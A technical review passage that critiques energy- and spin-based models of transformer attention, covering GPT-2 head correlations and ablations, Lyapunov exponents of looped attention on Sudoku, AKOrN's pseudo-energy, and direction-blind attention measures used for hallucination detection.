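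The asymmetry is easy to miss in the original papers. In their worked examples, Huo and Johnson set the query, key and value matrices to the identity, so there is no skew part. Their formula for the effect of position contains a sum of cosines of the distance between two tokens, so the sum has the same value for the previous and the next token. That sum is correct only when W is the identity. With a general W, the position codes would interact through W, and the result could depend on direction.

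Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, write the energy as a plain dot product of two spins and assume that the spins already include the effect of the query and key matrices. But those matrices turn each token into two vectors, W_Q x and W_K x. A single spin can represent a token as both query and key only if the two vectors agree, which makes W symmetric. Johnson and Huo report that their main effect also occurs when the matrices differ.

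### What the predictions depend on

Huo and Johnson get attention weights from H by comparing all the keys for one query, so they are using the row energy, which exists for any W. The match with a thermal system is exact, as they say, but it holds by definition, so no experiment on a trained head could contradict it.

We can use the row energy to compare keys for the same query. At temperature 1, a key whose energy is lower by 1 gets e times as much weight. Energies can't be compared across queries, because adding a constant to all the energies of one query leaves its weights unchanged.

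To predict the next token, Huo and Johnson add up the attention averages of all the queries to get a context vector, then choose the token whose vector has the largest dot product with the context vector. GPT-2, Johnson and Huo, and Bhattacharjee and Lee all use only the last position. In one example, the vocabulary is A, B, C and D, the prompt is ACB, and the model repeats D forever. Huo and Johnson attribute such repetition to the linear structure of H.

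In this example, however, H has no influence on the choice. The table gives the dot products of the four token vectors.

| | with A | with B | with C | with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.34 | 0.64 | 1.10 | 1.51 |
| D | 0.41 | 0.69 | 1.51 | 2.30 |

D has the largest value in every column, so it scores highest no matter what positive weights the head gives to the tokens in the text. The repetition happens because D has the longest vector.

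The attention weights do matter in Johnson and Huo's later example. Starting from the prompt A, the model produces B a few times and then switches to D. They use this switch as a model of an answer that starts well and turns bad. D takes over after n copies of B, where n is the following ratio rounded up:

Σ_P exp(s_BP) x_P · (x_B − x_D) / [ exp(s_BB) x_B · (x_D − x_B) ]

The sum runs over the prompt's tokens P, and s_BP is the score of B attending to P. Johnson and Huo use dot products as scores, but the same derivation works for any W. With their vectors, the ratio is 2.6, so D appears after three Bs.

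With a skew part added, W has rows (1, −2, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the value matrix is still the identity. The ratio becomes 4.5, and D appears after five Bs. With W^T, the ratio is 1.6, and D appears after two Bs. The joint pair energy is the same for W and W^T, so it could not predict this difference. The prediction depends only on the scores with B as the query, that is, on B's row energy.

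In these examples the token vectors stay fixed while the text grows, so the predictions do not require any energy to fall.

### The "effective field"

Bhattacharjee and Lee interpret a head's output as an effective field that acts on the possible next tokens. In a magnet, the effective field on a spin is the negative gradient of the energy with respect to that spin. They apply this rule in an appendix, but they differentiate H with respect to the key token, which gives W^T x_i, where x_i is the query.

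This is the reaction term that standard attention lacks. A head's output goes to the query, and differentiating with respect to the query gives W x_j instead. In the running example, b exerts the field (3, 1) on a when a attends to b, and (−1, 1) when b attends to a.

The appendix then moves from the derivative to the head's actual output, Σ_j A_ij V x_j. This step is an analogy, because we could derive the output from the query's conditional energy only if V matched W, and GPT-2's training does not impose such a match. The output is still a valid quantity to study.

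Once a head has produced an output vector N, however it computed it, the function −x · N is an energy for any candidate vector x. Bhattacharjee and Lee propose generating text with such a fixed field by letting a noisy token spin gradually turn towards N. They start from an equation for magnets in which the spin also circles the field. That equation contains a cross product, which exists only in three and seven dimensions, while GPT-2's token vectors have 768 entries. Their final version drops the circling. They have not yet tested the proposal.

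They suggest that the eigenvectors of W show the main collective patterns of meaning, just as the eigenvectors of a magnet's couplings J_ij show its collective waves. This suggestion would need a joint energy. But the indices of J_ij refer to spins, while those of W refer to entries of the token vectors. An asymmetric W can also have complex eigenvalues. The symmetric part of W has real eigenvalues, but its quadratic energy generally has a saddle at the origin.

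### The test on GPT-2

Bhattacharjee and Lee wrote 20 short prompts, most of them about simple facts, and paired each with a correct and an incorrect continuation. For "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of Germany is", the pair is "Berlin" and "Rome". GPT-2 gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and the final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For each prompt, they measured the logit of the correct token minus that of the incorrect one.

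The prediction for a single head has three steps. The formula first computes attention weights from the query and key matrices, with the last token of the prompt as the query. It then applies the value and output matrices to get the head's output N. The predicted logit difference is

N · (e_good − e_bad)

where e_good and e_bad are the embeddings of the two continuations.

H appears only in the first step, as a row energy. The rest is the ordinary computation of a head, followed by a projection onto the vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues had already split a transformer's logits into contributions from individual heads without using any energy. The formula would give the same predictions without any mention of spins, so their success or failure would not show whether GPT-2 has a conditional or joint energy.

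Bhattacharjee and Lee state at one point that they isolate the query-key interactions from the value pathway, but their formula includes both. They could test how much the query-key matrix contributes by setting W to zero, so that the head attends equally to all tokens, and repeating the analysis. If the correlation remained, it would come from the value pathway.

The formula also uses raw token embeddings for every head. In GPT-2, a head's input also contains position information and, from the second layer on, the output of earlier layers. GPT-2 normalises this input and adds biases to the queries and keys. The formula does not depend on word order, except for which token comes last, so it predicts the same gap between "Berlin" and "Rome" if "France" and "Germany" trade places. Its predictions can therefore differ from what a head contributes. Recording each head's output during the run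 would avoid this.

A smaller difficulty is that GPT-2 splits some of the continuations into more than one token, so no single embedding represents the whole answer. For example, it splits "twenty-four" into at least three.

### The best of 144 heads

For each head, Bhattacharjee and Lee computed the correlation between the predicted and measured logit differences over the 20 prompts, then ranked the heads by absolute correlation. The strongest was L3H5, head 5 in layer 3, with r = −0.691 and a p-value of 0.00074. Its r² is 0.478, which they interpret as one head accounting for nearly half of the variance in the full model's logit differences.

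The p-value would be appropriate if they had chosen L3H5 before seeing the data. With 144 heads to choose from, a strong correlation is much more likely to appear by chance. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests:

144 × 0.000738 ≈ 0.106

If none of the heads had a real correlation and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 10%. To pass the usual 5% threshold after correction, |r| would have to be about 0.72. The result falls only slightly short, so it is suggestive but not significant.

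Bonferroni's correction can be too strict when the tests are not independent, which may be the case here because all the heads receive the same prompts. A permutation test would account for this by shuffling the measured differences among the prompts many times and recording the strongest of the 144 correlations after each shuffle. Testing L3H5 alone on new prompts would be simpler and would need no correction.

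The strength of the correlation is also uncertain, because there are only twenty prompts. An ordinary 95% interval for r runs from about −0.87 to −0.36, or between 13% and 75% of the variance. Even this range is too optimistic, because picking the strongest of many noisy correlations tends to exaggerate its strength.

The negative sign means that the formula's prediction for L3H5 tends to fall when the full model favors the correct answer more strongly. Bhattacharjee and Lee conclude that the head works against the rest of the model. This is possible, but the spin picture did not predict it. The ranking ignored the sign, so a positive correlation of the same size would have counted equally as support.

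### Removing two heads

Bhattacharjee and Lee tested the causal role of L3H5 on one prompt, "Lions are carnivores. Cows are". GPT-2 prefers "omnivores" to "herbivores" here, so the baseline difference is negative. They set the output of L3H5 to zero and measured the difference again. As a control, they did the same with L0H0, a first-layer head whose predictions correlated only weakly with the model's behaviour.

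| Head removed | Logit difference | Odds of "omnivores" to "herbivores" |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.85 | 2.3 |
| L3H5 | −0.88 | 2.4 |
| L0H0 | −1.72 | 5.6 |

The odds follow from the logits at a sampling temperature of 1. In one formula, Bhattacharjee and Lee divide the logit difference by 8, which would make the baseline odds only 1.1. GPT-2 uses that scale factor inside its attention heads but not in its final softmax.

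Removing L3H5 lowered the difference by 0.03, while removing the control changed it by 0.87. The paper describes L3H5 both as opposing the correct answer and as opposing whichever answer the full model ranks higher. On this prompt the model ranks the wrong answer higher, so removing L3H5 should raise the difference if the first description is right and lower it if the second is. The observed drop is too small to support either description.

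The reported ablations do not support the abstract's claim that removing the heads most aligned with the spin picture causes the expected shifts and confirms a causal link. Bhattacharjee and Lee are more careful in the main text, where they conclude that many heads interact in ways that depend on the context. The large effect of removing L0H0 isn't specific evidence about that head's function, because a change in the first layer can disturb everything after it.

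A better test would remove each head on every prompt and compare the measured changes with the predicted contributions. This would give 2,880 comparisons instead of two.

The paper also reports that the average entropy of GPT-2's next-token distribution rose from about 0.2 to 14 bits as the sampling temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.5. Any softmax over fixed logits becomes more even as its temperature rises, so this result does not test the spin picture of attention heads.

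Bhattacharjee and Lee published the paper in *Physical Review E* in January 2026, with the same claims in the abstract. No one seems to have published a replication or critique of it yet.

### Other spin models of attention

A more ambitious design builds on the same picture. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Transformer*, give each position a spin s_i and write the energy as

−Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i · s_j

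where the coupling J_ij is proportional to q_i · k_j and "optionally symmetrized and normalized". They say that attention updates can be viewed as approximate moves towards lower energy.

Without the optional step, the sum uses only the scores with i < j, in which the earlier token is the query. A causal mask removes these scores, so for a model like GPT-2 the energy would leave out every score between different tokens that attention uses. With the optional step, each coupling becomes the average of the scores in the two directions, which is the score from the symmetric part of W. Every pair then has a single coupling, but averaging also removes the information that previous-token and induction heads can depend on.

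Symmetric couplings would still not guarantee that attention lowers this energy, because the couplings change as the tokens move and the attention update uses a separate value matrix. The abstract of *Physical Transformer* reports better stability and long-run accuracy than naive baselines on toy problems in numerical integration and dynamical systems. These problems do not test whether the heads of a trained language model lower an energy.

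Bhattacharjee and Lee also cite an earlier result by Rende and colleagues, which links attention to a spin model more precisely. It applies to a single layer that handles positions and token contents separately. For such a layer, learning to fill in masked words amounts to fitting a Potts model, in which each spin can have more than two states. The fitting method, pseudolikelihood, learns the distribution of each spin given all the others. Such distributions do not always fit together into one model. For two spins s_1 and s_2 with values ±1, suppose that

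P(s_1 | s_2) ∝ exp(w_12 s_1 s_2),  P(s_2 | s_1) ∝ exp(w_21 s_1 s_2)

A joint distribution with both of these properties exists only if w_12 = w_21. Row energies have the same limitation.

In *Boltzmann Attention* (2026), the spins represent decisions about which keys to attend to, rather than tokens. For a given query, each key gets a spin of +1 for "attend" or −1 for "ignore". The attention score acts like an external field on one spin, and the spins do not interact, so the decisions would be independent if softmax did not require the weights to add up to one. The paper adds learnable couplings between the spins. Huo and Johnson treat the same score as an interaction between two spins, so describing a head in terms of spins does not establish that its tokens interact like the parts of a magnet.

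## Describing attention dynamics without an energy

Without an energy, we can still ask whether the tokens settle, oscillate or move chaotically. The Jacobian describes how a small disturbance changes in one instant or one step, and Lyapunov exponents describe how quickly it grows or shrinks on average over many steps. Both apply to any query-key matrix W and value matrix V.

### Eigenvalues of the Jacobian

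Earlier sections used the symmetry of the Jacobian to test for a gradient flow. The Jacobian's eigenvalues at a resting point describe the motion nearby. If an eigenvalue is a + ib, a small displacement in the matching directions changes in size like e^(at). If b is not zero, the displacement also oscillates with period 2π/|b|. The tokens return to rest after a small displacement if every a is negative, and some displacements grow if any a is positive. If the largest a is zero, the Jacobian alone does not determine whether the resting point is stable.

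A system with a complex eigenvalue at a resting point cannot be a gradient flow in any smooth metric. The spiral from the first section, whose eigenvalues are −1 ± i, is an example. Real eigenvalues do not prove that a system is a gradient flow, since it could still have a cycle elsewhere.

In a looped model, each step multiplies a displacement by an eigenvalue of the step's Jacobian, so the displacement shrinks if the eigenvalue's absolute value is below one. A step of length η turns an eigenvalue λ of the continuous system into 1 + ηλ. For the spiral this gives 1 − η ± iη, whose absolute value is below one only if η is less than 1. With the symmetric part alone, steps of any length up to 2 would be stable, so the skew part halves the longest stable step here, even though it doesn't make the continuous system unstable.

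### A rotation in discrete steps

Tomihari and Karakida isolate this effect with a pure rotation, dx/dt = Ωx, where Ω is a skew matrix. In continuous time, x circles the origin at a constant distance. In discrete time with step size η, x becomes x + ηΩx. The added vector is perpendicular to x, so every step moves x further from the origin. If Ω turns the plane at speed ω, each step multiplies the length of x by √(1 + η²ω²). The growth is slower for smaller η, but it occurs at any nonzero step size.

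Dividing x by its length after each step keeps it on the circle. The table compares the three versions for ω = 1 and η = 0.1, with x starting at length one.

| | Length after 10 units of time | Eigenvalues of the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous time | 1 | ±i |
| Discrete steps | 1.64 | 1 ± 0.1i |
| Discrete steps with normalisation | 1 | 0 and 0.995 |

Normalisation stops the growth, but each step still rotates x by 5.71 degrees, compared with 5.73 degrees in continuous time. Earlier designs for other networks added a damping term to Ω, which can also prevent the growth but usually makes the oscillation die out.

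Tomihari and Karakida prove that no eigenvalue of the normalised step exceeds one in absolute value, assuming that Ω rotates all directions at the same speed. This bound can fail when the speeds differ. Suppose x rotates at speed 1 in one plane, and a small disturbance lies in another plane that rotates at speed 3. With η = 0.1, the disturbance still grows by about 4% per step, because normalisation divides only by the growth in the slower plane.

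For attention itself, they prove a bound on the largest singular value of the Jacobian, which is the most that one step can stretch a small disturbance:

σ(step) ≤ (g/R) (1 + η σ(attention))

Here g is the largest gain in the normalisation layer, and R is a lower bound on the tokens' lengths just before normalisation. Long tokens therefore make the step less sensitive. The bound is loose, because the known limit on σ(attention) grows with the number of tokens, while the normalised value stayed about the same in tests on untrained attention.

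### Lyapunov exponents

Nearby points on the circle always stay the same distance apart, because every step turns them by the same angle. The eigenvalue 0.995 in the table seems to imply that they move closer together, but the eigenvalues of a single step are misleading here because x keeps moving, so each step has a different Jacobian.

Lyapunov exponents avoid this problem by multiplying the Jacobians along the whole path. If D_T is the product for T steps and σ_i(D_T) are its singular values, the exponents are

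λ_i = lim (1/T) log σ_i(D_T)

as T goes to infinity. For the normalised rotation, the exponent along the circle is zero, as it should be. An exponent of 0.1 means that a small difference grows by about 10% per step and doubles every seven steps.

If the tokens come to rest at a stable point, no exponent is positive. But negative exponents do not imply an energy, because a loop that keeps jumping between two attracting states also has negative exponents.

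### Looped attention on Sudoku

Tomihari and Karakida measured the exponents of models that solve Sudoku puzzles. Their main model, ItrSA (iterative self-attention), repeats a single update:

X ← RMSNorm( X + η (C + MSA(X)) )

C is the encoded puzzle, which the model adds again in every round. MSA is ordinary multi-head attention, and RMSNorm is a normalisation step with learned gains. The model was trained with 16 rounds on puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits, and was also tested on harder puzzles with 17 to 34.

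Only models with normalisation reached high accuracy, and their exponents were close to zero. Tomihari and Karakida report that the largest exponent of successful models was about +0.1. Symmetric models with an energy had negative exponents and lower accuracy. The paper plots these accuracies but does not list them.

The comparison with symmetric models is unfair. Their training was unstable, so they were trained for only one epoch (one pass through the training data) instead of the standard 100, as were the models without normalisation. The lower accuracy could come from the short training rather than from the symmetry or the negative exponents.

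The exponents are rough estimates, based on 16 steps and one randomly selected sample. Over 16 steps, an exponent of 0.1 multiplies a difference by only about five, and a difference could grow that much at first even in a system that later settles.

A longer run gives better evidence. Tomihari and Karakida ran ItrSA for 128 rounds, disturbed the state slightly, and compared the disturbed and undisturbed trajectories over the next 10,000 rounds. The distance between them grew, and the state kept switching rapidly between two clusters. If this switching never stops, the loop has no continuous strict Lyapunov function. But an asymmetric matrix may not be the cause, because steps that are too long can also make a system jump back and forth across a minimum of its energy.

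The model can give a fixed answer while its state keeps moving, possibly because the final readout uses the lengths of weighted sums of parts of the tokens and is designed to ignore their phase. Accuracy improved when the model ran for more rounds than in training.

Models with one or two heads did poorly, and those with eight did best. Across these models, accuracy was positively correlated with the average exponent, but this doesn't show that higher exponents improve accuracy, since adding heads changes much more than the exponents.

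The exponents followed the same trend in image classification. In a small language-modelling test, ItrSA's largest exponent was 0.196 and its validation loss was 5.67, close to the 5.58 of a GPT-2 model trained on the same data. But the GPT-2 model was a weak baseline because it had overfitted badly, with a training loss of 1.49.

### Penalties on asymmetry and on large weights

Tomihari and Karakida also tested whether pushing a model towards an energy helps. During training, they added a penalty to the loss:

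| Σ_h V_h − (Σ_h V_h)^T |²

where V_h is the combined value and output matrix of head h. They also required the full value and output weights to be orthogonal matrices. The penalised model was less accurate than the original. Orthogonality alone already lowered accuracy, and stronger penalties lowered both the accuracy and the average exponent further.

They conclude that the result casts doubt on the energy-based view for practical applications. The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion, because the penalty does not act on the query and key weights. A model can reduce the penalty to zero while every W_h keeps a large skew part and V_h stays unrelated to W_h.

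The penalty does not even make each V_h symmetric, although the paper says it does. Suppose V_1 has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and V_2 has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Their sum is symmetric and orthogonal, so the penalty is zero, but neither matrix is symmetric.

A stricter version of the model, with the weight conditions of their multi-head energy result built in directly, had the lowest accuracy and the smallest average exponent. This is closer to a real test, but those conditions also halve the rank of each head and fix the strength of its matches, which could explain the lower accuracy. The model also takes finite, normalised steps, which the energy result does not cover.

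The single-head version of the penalty failed to reduce even the training loss. Models with one or two heads also did poorly without any penalty, so this failure is only weak evidence against symmetry.

Another penalty, which pushes the largest singular value of every attention weight matrix towards one, did improve both ItrSA and a related model called AKOrN. It limits how much a step can amplify disturbances. It doesn't constrain the balance between the symmetric part S and the skew part T, so its success is not evidence for or against asymmetry. Tomihari and Karakida chose the penalty strengths by accuracy on the harder test puzzles, which may exaggerate the gains.

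These results are mainly about attention without a causal mask, position encoding or feed-forward layers, so they may not carry over to ordinary looped language models.

### The pseudo-energy of AKOrN

AKOrN, a design by Miyato and colleagues (2025), is based on the Kuramoto model of coupled oscillators. It splits each token into short vectors of unit length, the oscillators. In every round, a skew matrix rotates them and attention pulls them towards new directions. Miyato and colleagues found that the following quantity tends to fall while the model works on a puzzle, and that lower values go with better answers:

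E = −Σ_i x_i · y_i

Here y_i is the attention output for token i plus that token's part of the input C. E is low when tokens already point in the direction of their updates. Tomihari and Karakida call E a pseudo-energy because no theorem guarantees that it decreases in AKOrN.

A small example shows how such a quantity can fall for a long time without being a Lyapunov function. Three tokens lie on a circle with W = 0, so they attend equally to each other. We set C = 0 and V = 0.20 I + 2.30 J, where J again turns vectors anticlockwise by 90 degrees. Two tokens start at the same point, and the third starts 120 degrees clockwise from them. The pair moves anticlockwise throughout, while the third token moves clockwise for part of the time, and the pair eventually reaches it from behind.

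The pseudo-energy first rises from −0.20 to −0.07, until the pair and the third token are at opposite points of the circle. It then falls steadily to −0.60 as the tokens come together, so someone who watched only this stage would miss the earlier rise. The cluster keeps circling after the pseudo-energy settles at −0.60.

Tomihari and Karakida explain the fall in AKOrN using the Jacobian of attention, B. They find that the attention output stays close to Bx in direction, where x lists the entries of all tokens. If we replace the output by Bx and ignore C, the pseudo-energy becomes

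E ≈ −½ x^T (B + B^T) x

This is low when x lies mostly along eigenvectors of B + B^T with large positive eigenvalues. In the experiment, the share of x's squared length along the top 2% of these eigenvectors grew to nearly 40%. The loop therefore resembles power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix and rescales it, turning it towards a leading eigenvector.

The same curves looked similar when Tomihari and Karakida calculated them using only the attention weights from the start of inference. This suggests that the query-key matrices have most of their effect early, by setting attention weights that later change little. With fixed weights, attention is multiplication by a fixed matrix.

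The explanation makes it plausible that the pseudo-energy E falls, but does not guarantee it. The skew part of B cancels out of the formula for E but still affects where x moves next. It can turn x away from the leading eigenvectors of B + B^T, which raises E.

### Direction in attention matrices

Some tools look for hallucinations (false statements by a language model) in the eigenvalues or singular values of its attention matrices. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, prove that many such measures cannot detect the direction of attention. They divide the weight that token i gives token j by the square root of the total attention that token j receives:

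M_ij = A_ij / √(Σ_k A_kj)

A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values and the same symmetric part, so any measure that depends only on the singular values of M, or only on the eigenvalues of its symmetric part, is the same for M and M^T. For example, let M have rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), so that only the second token attends to the first. In M^T, the first token attends to the second instead, but both matrices have singular values 1 and 0.

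The limit applies to two published methods, LapEigvals and the attention-based part of LLM-Check. It resembles the earlier result that the pair energy is the same for W and W^T. In an encoder, measures with this limit cannot distinguish a previous-token head from a next-token head with the transposed matrix. Methods that use eigenvectors and treat queries and keys differently can avoid the limit.

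#### The asymmetry coefficient

To measure how much of M is asymmetric, Dahlem and colleagues define

G = |M_skew| / |M|

where M_skew = (M − M^T)/2. G is zero for a symmetric matrix. It measures the amount of asymmetry but not its direction, since it is also the same for M and M^T.

G uses the attention weights after the mask and the softmax, so it does not measure the skew part of W either. For the two tokens in the running example, G is 0.27 with the full matrix W and 0.10 with its symmetric part S. A causal mask makes G positive whenever a token attends to an earlier one, even if W is symmetric.

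For causal heads, the trace identity from the section on trained heads gives a simple formula:

G² = ½ (1 − Σ_i M_ii² / |M|²)

The sum covers only the diagonal of M, which contains each token's attention to itself. In a decoder, G therefore depends only on how large the diagonal entries are compared with the rest. It is zero if every token attends only to itself, as Dahlem and colleagues also prove, and about 0.71 if no token attends to itself. The values of 0.5 to 0.65 that they report for Pythia models correspond to diagonal shares of 50% down to 16%.

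The mask also makes the loss of direction less serious in decoders. Every entry of M below the diagonal is twice the matching entry of its symmetric part, so the symmetric part determines the whole matrix, although the eigenvalues of the symmetric part alone generally do not.

#### Results on hallucination benchmarks

Dahlem and colleagues gave models correct and hallucinated answers from three benchmarks and tested whether the attention measures could separate them. They report AUROC, the chance that a random hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a random correct one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On HaluEval, answer length alone gave an AUROC of 0.96, so they corrected the scores for length.

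The table shows the corrected scores for the variation of G across heads.

| Models | Benchmark | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the 15 main combinations | All three | 0.53–0.63 |
| Flan-T5 decoder | HaluEval | 0.78 |
| Pythia-160M | HaluEval | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Llama 3.1 | HaluEval | 0.54–0.65 |

For each measure, Dahlem and colleagues used the labels to decide whether high or low values indicate a hallucination, so a score can never be below 0.5, and even useless measures will tend to score slightly above it. Both strong results come from HaluEval, which they describe as the most confounded benchmark because length almost determines the label. The high value for Pythia-160M did not recur in the newer models, so they attribute it to that model.

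Measures that ignore direction did better on the newer models, with scores of 0.66 to 0.79 on HaluEval. One of them is conductance, which is low when attention hardly connects some group of tokens with the rest. Hallucinated answers tended to have low conductance on HaluEval and high conductance on MedHallu, a medical benchmark. Labelled examples would therefore be needed to determine whether a detector should flag low or high conductance.

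Adding G to these measures improved the separation significantly in 5 of the 15 main combinations and worsened it significantly in one. The average gain was 0.012. One of the five improvements involves cross-attention, even though the paper states that G is undefined there because the matrix is not square.

G is a weak signal of hallucination in most of the models tested, and in a decoder it measures only self-attention. These results do not show whether models need directed attention.

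Detecting direction requires a measure that changes sign when M is transposed. Dahlem and colleagues suggest comparing M − M^T with a template. For an encoder, a template with 1 just below the diagonal, −1 just above it and 0 elsewhere would give previous-token heads a positive score and next-token heads a negative one. They report that a signed score recovered the lost direction in exploratory tests but did not work uniformly as a hallucination detector.
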